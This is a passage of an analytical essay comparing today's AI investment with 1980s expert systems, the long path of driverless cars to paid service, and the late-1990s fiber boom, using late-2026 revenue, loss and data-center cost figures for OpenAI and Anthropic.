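Today's language models are far more general than expert systems were. XCON could only configure DEC computers, while one language model can write software, translate a contract and explain a medical test. Its developer can spread the cost of building it over customers with very different needs, as Oracle could with its database. Language models also handle unfamiliar cases much better, because they have learned from an enormous range of text. They still make confident mistakes, which may look as convincing as correct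 answers.

Adding a task is also much cheaper. McDermott needed most of a year to bring XCON into service, and DEC then had to hire a team. A user can give a language model a new task in a sentence or two, but a company that wants dependable results may still have to connect the model to its records, test it and pay people to check its work. These costs recur with each new use, much as the cost of writing rules did in the 1980s.

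Senator cites a finding that 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. 80,000 Hours objects that the study counted only custom tools for specific tasks, built on the much weaker models of 2024, while most people use a general chatbot. The objection is a good one, but it also suggests that the likeness to the 1980s is closest in the projects that failed, because they most resembled expert systems.

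VP-Expert, the best-selling expert-system tool for personal computers, had sold about 60,000 copies by early 1990, many of them to schools. More than a billion people now use AI, and Senator reports that 78 percent of organizations use it for at least one function. Keeping a language model up to date requires expensive retraining, but each new model serves every customer, whereas DEC's 59 specialists maintained systems for DEC alone.

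Companies are also risking far more money now, with over $252 billion invested in AI in 2024, more than 80 times the 1985 estimate after adjusting for inflation. Much of that money buys specialized hardware, as it did in the 1980s, but the companies selling it are much richer. If cheaper general-purpose chips ever became good enough for AI, the makers of specialized chips could suffer as Symbolics did, while everyone else paid less to use the models.

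The 1980s are a better precedent for a method reaching its limits than for customers abandoning AI. The expert-system companies had paying customers, but that did not lead them to the next method. The leading textbooks of the time left out neural networks, the technology behind today's models, or dismissed them in a couple of sentences. A small number of researchers kept working on them under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and neural networks did not take over the field until the 2010s. If language models reached a similar limit, AI companies would have far more money than Teknowledge had to look for a replacement, but the search could still take many years.

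## Driverless cars: two decades from demonstration to paid service

Driverless cars show that turning a one-time demonstration into a deployed service can take many years, many miles of driving and a lot of money. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, gave up on a self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and tried again in 2004, this time by offering a prize. Within four years, university teams had built cars that drove themselves across a desert and through staged city traffic. But the public could not buy a ride without a driver until 2020, and in late 2026 California still bars the leading service from its freeways.

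### The DARPA races

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 131.6 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 54 minutes (19.1 mph) | $2 million |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 11 | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes (about 14 mph) | $2 million |

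The best vehicle in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge was Sandstorm, a Hummer that misjudged a sharp bend by six inches and ran off the edge of the road, according to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) reports that the Hummer broke off its front fender and lost the sensors there, so it had only satellite positioning to steer by. It then left the course and got stuck on a rock, and its tires caught fire.

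Nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists got farther than Sandstorm had. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour, according to Vision Systems Design. Stanley's lasers measured the ground just ahead, and its software used those measurements to learn what drivable ground looked like in images from its camera, which had a longer range. Sandstorm came second, about 11 minutes behind.

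The 2007 race added traffic. The cars had to merge, park and take turns at intersections among other robots and human-driven cars. A Carnegie Mellon team won. DARPA removed five of the 11 cars, and the entries from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. The 11 cars drove a combined 660 miles at most, so they had at least one collision per 660 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one crash per 260,000 miles, including unreported crashes, according to figures in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND. One collision is a tiny sample, but it suggests that the best robots of 2007 crashed hundreds of times as often per mile as ordinary drivers.

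### From Google's project to paying passengers

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and recruited Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon's. The company's founders set ten 100-mile routes for the cars to complete without a person taking over. The cars had completed all ten by the end of 2010, but these were still demonstrations, because the team could retry each route until a car succeeded.

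Google then let employees use the cars on freeways, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras recorded some of them looking at their phones and even sleeping. Google concluded that people would not reliably supervise a car that seldom needed them, and decided to build one that needed no driver. Such a car was much harder to build, because nobody in it could correct its mistakes.

In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win and 11 years after Google began the project.

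Most forecasts had been far more optimistic. In 2012 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and General Motors planned a robotaxi service for 2019. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day, but in November 2026 it was providing a little over half a million trips a week.

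Growth was also hard to predict after the service started. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and said they could reach a million by early 2026. Weekly rides roughly doubled in the next year and a half.

### Ford and GM stop paying

In 2017, Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a new company. Volkswagen joined in 2020 with cash and assets worth $2.6 billion. Both withdrew in October 2022, Argo closed, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford turned to driver-assistance features, which it could sell in the cars it was already making.

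GM's subsidiary Cruise got further and began selling driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. GM had forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

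Cruise had paying passengers, and nobody seriously doubted that people would buy taxi rides. But fares covered little of Cruise's costs, so its survival depended on GM's expectations. Under the rule used here, a sponsor pays while *p* × *V* exceeds *C*. The accident lowered *p*, the chance of success, and raised *C*, the cost of getting there. *V*, the value to GM of a successful robotaxi business, probably fell too, because Waymo was ahead.

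Alphabet could also afford to wait longer. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, equal to roughly a quarter of GM's net income. Alphabet's experimental businesses, of which Waymo is the largest, lost $4.1 billion that year, less than 6 percent of Alphabet's net income. Alphabet kept funding driverless cars through 11 years without a public service because it expected demand, but Ford and GM stopped despite expecting the same. If Alphabet had been as short of money or patience as they were, a working technology might have disappeared from American streets for years, even though there would have been customers for it.

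### Why ordinary driving was the easy part

By 2010 Google's cars could handle most of what happens on a road. Most of the remaining failures came from rare situations, which are so varied that cars often encounter one.

Suppose a car cannot handle 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each kind comes up once in 10 million miles. The car will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is about once a year for a typical American driver. Engineers have to discover each kind before they can fix it, and each fix removes only a thousandth of the failures. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015. In that distance they would have met only about 120 of the 1,000 kinds, and engineers would have had to anticipate the rest. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet almost all of them within a year. Large-scale service therefore speeds up learning,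 but a company's cars have to be fairly safe before it can start that service.

Situations that developers did not anticipate can lead to fatal crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, as she was. It detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never determined that she was walking into the car's path. The employee in the driver's seat was looking away.

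### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Even a car that handles rare situations well needs a long record to prove it, because human drivers seldom have serious crashes. Kalra and Paddock start with a car that has no failures at all. If its probability of a failure in any one mile is *F*, its probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *F*, the car must drive far enough that a car with failure rate *F* would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through without a failure:

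(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F*, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109, and *n*, the distance the cars must drive without a death, is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for them would take only about 3.9 million miles.

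This test shows only that the car is no worse than the chosen rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, those hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. They conclude that developers will need other methods besides test driving to prove safety before they put cars on sale.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies update their software frequently, so miles driven with last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. A developer that waited for a complete record before each update would rarely improve its cars.

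### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week without a human driver by early 2026, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate, 275 million miles takes about 16 months. Its cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles by the end of June. Some have been present at fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. Waymo therefore cannot simply apply the test for a failure-free record, so it compares crash rates instead.

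Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Waymo counts every crash in which its vehicle made contact, whoever was at fault. The human rate comes from police reports in the same areas, excludes freeways, and is weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo then raises it to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

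The best outside check on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. They had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

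The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. That could explain part of the difference in injuries, but not why the cars have fewer crashes. Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes. The evidence that Waymo is safer than the average human driver on city streets is now strong.

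### The freeway suspension

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. Three cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, then changed its software and began restoring the rides in late July.

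Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had no fix for it as of November 30. Federal regulators are separately examining whether an earlier software change fixed how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses. Most of the incidents reported to them happened after the change, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

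The recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions or injuries. At four million miles a week, that is about one incident every two million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, because the cars drove mostly on city streets. One test car driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would have taken about ten years to cover two million miles. A comparison of crash rates would miss all 11 incidents, although a car among road workers on a freeway is plainly dangerous. A fleet can therefore have a good average record and still have a specific fault that regulators are right to act on.

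### What deployment requires

Waymo's long route to paid service, and Cruise's failure to stay in business, suggest five conditions that a demonstration does not have to meet.

1. Reliability without supervision. The product has to work when nobody is ready to take over, and the company has to be able to show that it does. Some human help can remain. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. They answer a car's questions when it is unsure what to do. Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers of all kinds for each car in 2023, The New York Times reported, so it had removed the driver without removing much of the labor.

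2. Cost per use. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, roughly $5 more than an Uber. Passengers were evidently willing to pay extra. But half a million rides a week at $20 would bring in only about $520 million a year, and Waymo raised $16 billion from Alphabet and other investors in February 2026. That works out to about $116,000 per car per year, out of which Waymo must pay for the vehicle, charging, cleaning, insurance and support before it recovers any of its research. It is introducing a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, but had only about 300 of them in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

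3. Legal permission. A regulator can grant it for one use and refuse it for another, or take it back. In August 2026 California's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. Three months later, another state agency closed the freeways to it.

4. Liability. Somebody has to answer for the harm when the product fails. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat and did not charge Uber. A car without a driver leaves the company as the obvious party to blame, so the company needs insurance and enough money to survive a bad accident.

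5. Fit with existing work. Waymo's passengers order a car with an app, as they already did with Uber, and need to learn almost nothing. The fit is much worse for police officers and road crews, who direct traffic with gestures, cones and parked vehicles because human drivers usually understand them. Either the cars must learn to read these signals as well as people do, or thousands of agencies must change how they work.

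A product can fail on any one of these conditions even if it does well on the others. Customers' willingness to pay helps most with cost and gives companies a reason to work on the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that a car will understand a police officer's hand signal or that a regulator will reopen a freeway. AI models for office and research work face the same conditions, usually with the advantage that a person can check a document before anyone relies on it.

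## What frontier AI earns and what it must earn

Frontier AI companies have far more customers than Concorde or Cruise did. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the companies building data centers are spending several times as much, because they expect AI revenue to grow many times over by the early 2030s. Customers clearly want AI, but it is much less certain that they will pay enough to cover its full cost.

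### Revenue and losses in late 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before going public. OpenAI is still privately owned, so its figures come from what it told investors and from documents The Wall Street Journal saw. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the two companies. The table adds Anthropic's second-quarter results from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted results in dollars are calculated from its margins.

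| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 18% | Almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating result ($ billion) | – | – | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating result ($ billion) | −10.1 | −10.9 | About +2.2 | About +2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | +19% | +15% |

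The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out staff pay in shares and some charitable donations, which together came to about $3.1 billion in the third quarter. Paying staff in shares is a real cost, although shareholders bear it instead of customers, so the operating result is the better test of whether customers cover the full cost.

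Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter, while OpenAI's covered about 48%, even on the adjusted figures. The companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI may record only $80 of revenue. Anthropic's method makes it look larger but does not change its profit.

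Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of that loss has almost nothing to do with whether customers pay enough. It was an accounting adjustment for convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company.

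The writer Benjamin Todd says in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the two companies' combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion by July. The quarterly results roughly support him. Their combined revenue, multiplied by four, was $73 billion for the second quarter and $108 billion for the third, so the annualized figure probably passed $100 billion around the end of July.

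Annualized revenue is easy to get wrong. In October OpenAI's figure turned out to be $20 billion lower than earlier estimates, and the news helped push the Nasdaq down 1.25 percent in a day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). The correction lowered the figure from about $70 billion to $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the gap to accounting. Technology shares fell again in early December after The Guardian reported that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and had struggled to increase sales since September, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

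### Businesses, consumers and programmers

Most of OpenAI's recent revenue growth came from businesses. Blake reports that business customers provided more than half of its revenue in the third quarter, helped by tools that write software. Business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter, according to TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If it rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, that increase made up roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's growth that quarter, and all other revenue, including from consumers, rose by less than a fifth. Most of OpenAI's huge consumer audience pays nothing.

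Anthropic has sold mainly to businesses from the start, and programming is the best-known use of its models. In February 2026 it put the annualized revenue of Claude Code, its programming tool, at more than $2.5 billion out of a total of $14 billion. That figure understates how important programming is to Anthropic's revenue, because other companies build coding tools on its models and pay it for each use.

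Programming suits language models unusually well because the work is expensive, a computer can test much of the result, and programmers adopt new tools quickly. A company that gets this much revenue from programmers has not yet shown that accountants, nurses and builders will pay as much, and the size of the planned investment assumes that many professions will.

Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers. Nolan reports that its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing products. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so it may have to turn away some demand.

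### Bills that come due later

Anthropic came close to breaking even while growing extremely fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion over its whole history. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that AI companies sell every answer at a loss.

But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and data centers. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem, puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, so if sales stopped growing, computing alone would use up all its revenue. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion is due before the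 end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year.

Anthropic may be able to avoid about $213.8 billion of this spending, which depends on conditions that suppliers have not yet met or on contracts that the parties can end. The other $680 billion or so is harder to avoid. The British and French governments also signed an agreement on Concorde that they could not easily leave, but they could tax the public to pay for it.

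Anthropic faces a financial risk whether it orders too little computing capacity or too much. It swung from an operating profit to a loss in the third quarter largely because it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts. A company that orders too little capacity has to find more at short notice or turn customers away, but it has to pay for idle machines if it orders too much.

### AI companies as one another's customers

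The combined revenue of AI companies is larger than the amount their final customers pay, because the companies also pay each other. Suppose a bank pays a small software company $100 for a coding assistant. The software company pays Anthropic $70 to run it, Anthropic pays Amazon $50 for computing, and Amazon pays Nvidia $30 for chips. The four companies record $250 of revenue, although only $100 came from outside the industry.

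Investors' money can add to the total without any new customer. If the software company raises $40 from investors and spends it on a free trial of its assistant, Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia may all record more revenue even though the bank pays nothing more. That revenue disappears when investors stop funding free trials.

Large companies make similar deals with one another. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Such a deal can make sense for everyone, since Anthropic gets computing it needs and its investors get a share in a growing business. But some of Microsoft's sales to Anthropic then depend on money that Microsoft and Nvidia supplied, so the sales are weaker evidence of demand than a bank's AI subscription.

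Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together avoids most of this double counting, because neither is a major customer of the other. The total still includes sales to start-ups that depend on investors' money, and neither company has published how much of its revenue comes from them.

Anthropic's share sale in November shows how much more money can come from investors than from customers. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That is almost two and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

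### More than a trillion dollars a year

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, has made one of the most detailed estimates of what the American data centers will cost. The September draft of his Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts of power. About 167 megawatts reach the computers, enough for some 1,170 cabinets of chips at around $4 million each. The rest goes mainly to cooling.

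| Part of the campus | Cost for 200 megawatts | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Buildings | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Extra power supply | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh's draft projected that companies would complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Spending on projects due to open after 2032 brought the total to $10.3 trillion. Eisenhammer reported in *AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out* (2026), a Reuters analysis, that Van Nieuwerburgh lowered his estimate in October. The new estimate is up to about $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, or 3.2 percent of GDP a year. Apollo cost about 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak.

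According to the September draft, the expected investment is larger relative to the economy than any of the great American booms in canals, railroads, electricity, highways and telecommunications. The October figure averages more than $1.1 trillion a year, more than the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025. If private investors stopped investing, a government could pay for a few laboratories and data centers, but it would struggle to replace spending on this scale.

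The richest technology companies can no longer pay for all of their capital spending out of their earnings. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised their combined capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses generate. That is also more than seven times the combined annualized third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair because a data center serves customers for years, but spending is still far ahead of revenue.

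The companies fill the gap with loans, leases and joint ventures. In October 2025 Meta put Hyperion, a huge data-center project in Louisiana, into a joint venture. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of it. Meta rents the site instead of buying it, which gives the investors income from a rich tenant. The lease runs for four years at first, and Meta can then extend it. If Meta leaves, it has promised to make up part of any fall in the site's value.

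Such arrangements spread the risk, but they can increase losses for the buildings' owners. Suppose a venture builds a data center for $10 billion, with $8 billion in loans and $2 billion from its owners. If demand weakens and the site loses 20 percent of its value, the owners lose their entire $2 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same point about "a relatively modest deterioration" in demand, and adds that these debts are hard for outsiders to see.

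### How fast revenue would have to grow

To earn a 10 percent return on the investment, the American AI industry would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032, on the October figures. The short life of chips is a large part of the reason. An asset that costs *K*, lasts *n* years and has to return a fraction *r* each year must bring in

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

every year. If chips last five years and everything else lasts 20, a gigawatt that costs $41 billion must bring in about $8.9 billion a year at a 10 percent return, and the chips account for $7.4 billion of it. If the chips lasted eight years, the total would fall by about a quarter. The companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and research, so they need considerably more revenue than this.

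Starting from $100 billion in 2026, the yearly growth factor needed to reach $3.55 trillion in six years is

(3,550 / 100)^(1/6) ≈ 1.81.

Revenue would have to grow by about 80 percent a year, every year.

| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 100 | 181 | 329 | 596 | 1,080 | 1,960 | 3,550 |

The calculation overstates how fast revenue must grow, because the $100 billion covers only two companies while the $3.55 trillion is for the whole industry. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller firms also sell AI. If their sales to final customers already matched those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the starting point would be $200 billion and the industry's revenue would need to grow about 60 percent a year. Meta also earns money from AI indirectly, by using it to choose which advertisements people see.

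Companies can also build less if revenue falls behind. They would need the $3.55 trillion in revenue to justify the full construction plan, but much less if they cancelled half of the later projects. Investors could also accept a return below 10 percent. In both cases AI would keep its customers, although slower construction might slow the improvement of the models.

Even so, $3.55 trillion is about a tenth of the average US GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply. The world spent a little over $1.2 trillion on software in 2025, so software budgets could not cover it. Most of the money would have to come from what employers now spend on wages, roughly $15 trillion a year in the United States, or from products that do not exist yet.

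### Why the forecasts may be too low, or the hopes too high

Optimists can point out that forecasters have underestimated AI revenue before. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By his count, the two companies passed that level at least five months early. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its revenue in the first half of 2025.

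Growth of 80 percent a year amounts to 16 percent a quarter. Combined revenue grew by 48 percent between the second and third quarters, three times the necessary pace. Fast growth now would also lower the growth rate needed later. If revenue tripled in 2027 and doubled in 2028, it would reach $600 billion, and the industry would then need to grow by 56 percent a year until 2032.

But on the path in the table, the yearly increase in customer spending has to grow from $81 billion in 2027 to $1.6 trillion in 2032. Anthropic was able to grow many times over by selling to programmers and large companies that were eager to buy, but it can't win those customers a second time. OpenAI's difficulties since September suggest that even a company with excellent models can have a slow few months. OpenAI also cut prices sharply to get its sales growing again, so it has to sell much more to earn each extra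 dollar.

Sceptics doubt that the economy as a whole is getting enough out of AI to pay for it. JP Morgan wrote in August 2026 that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive," Eisenhammer reports. It estimated that productivity would have to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year for ten years to justify Nvidia's share price, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75 percent. After a decade, workers would produce 34 to 63 percent more per hour at the growth rates in JP Morgan's estimate, compared with 19 percent more at the rate the Budget Office expects.

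The consulting firm Bain thinks AI companies need more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue over the next five years. It concluded that productivity gains in existing markets would not be enough, and that some of the revenue must come from entirely new markets, such as robots or new battery materials. Bain's figure seems to be a five-year total, so it is much less demanding than the estimate of $3.55 trillion in a single year. Both estimates are careful, but they differ so much that there is reason not to rely too heavily on either.

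Anthropic's own economists assumed that the economy would grow by 2 percent in 2030 without AI, and modeled three scenarios in which AI raises growth to 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent. They did not say how likely each was. In a $35 trillion economy, the modest scenario adds about $140 billion of output that year, while the path in the table requires AI revenue to rise by nearly $500 billion. AI companies could still reach that revenue by selling abroad or by taking money that now goes to workers and other suppliers, but that would be hard. The middle scenario adds about $1.2 trillion, which would leave plenty for AI companies and their customers to share.

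The delay before AI's benefits arrive may be a bigger problem than their eventual size. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle told Reuters that revolutionary technologies have usually taken 10 to 50 years to raise productivity. Companies had to redesign factories to make full use of electricity, and they may have to reorganize offices to make full use of AI. Lenders want their money back sooner than that. The sceptics could therefore be right that investors will lose money, even if AI eventually delivers large benefits.

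### The fiber boom of the late 1990s

Telephone and internet companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they laid tens of millions of miles of optical fiber across the United States and under the oceans. They believed internet traffic was growing almost without limit. People in the industry often repeated a claim from the telephone company WorldCom that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year.

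The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated in *Internet traffic growth* (2003) that internet traffic was roughly doubling each year. American traffic grew about 16-fold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, compared with the roughly 25,000-fold growth that doubling every 100 days would have produced.

Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many colors of light down one fiber at once, so each fiber could carry far more data. By 2001 analysts estimated that customers were using less than 5 percent of the network's capacity. Several companies had built nearly identical routes, and with so much spare capacity they had to cut prices drastically to win business.

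Global Crossing, which had built a network linking more than 200 cities, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singapore company bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million. WorldCom filed in July 2002 with more than $100 billion of assets on its books, making it the largest American bankruptcy up to then. WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud, so overbuilding was not the only cause of its collapse.

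Internet traffic kept growing while the carriers were collapsing. Odlyzko estimated that American traffic roughly quadrupled in two years, from between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to between 80,000 and 140,000 at the end of 2002. New owners kept Global Crossing's cables running, much as Iridium's new owners kept its satellites in service, and another company bought the network in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt. Cheap capacity also helped later businesses such as online video.

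Some of the fiber companies' revenue came from one another. Global Crossing and Qwest, another network builder, exchanged capacity on their cables and recorded the exchanges as sales. American regulators later accused Qwest of improperly recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue, partly from such swaps. The deals among AI companies involve computing that customers use, and nobody has shown that they are fraudulent. But the fiber companies' experience is a reason to ask how much of the AI companies' revenue comes from outside the industry.

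Most of the fiber laid during the fiber boom was idle in 2001, whereas in 2026 Anthropic was buying computing at short notice because it needed more, so AI has no comparable glut yet. But an AI crash would leave less behind. Unused fiber is still good after 20 years, while about two-thirds of the cost of a data center goes into equipment that may be outdated in five. The buildings and power lines would last, and people could keep using the existing models cheaply for a while, but then someone would have to buy new chips.

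### Paying to win

The contrast between Apollo and AI assumes that AI companies are spending to make a profit. Most of them are, but prestige and national rivalry also motivate the spending.

The US government treats AI as a race. In January 2025, President Donald Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate data-center project from the White House, with plans to invest $500 billion, mostly private money. In July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In November it began the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, which Trump compared in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Funds tied to the Abu Dhabi government have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they may want influence and technology as well as profit.

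Direct government purchases are still small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about 1 percent of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. Official support can also disappear. Anthropic has since sued the Pentagon and lists the dispute among the risks to its business. Governments help more by speeding up permits for power plants and data centers and restricting the sale of advanced chips to rivals.

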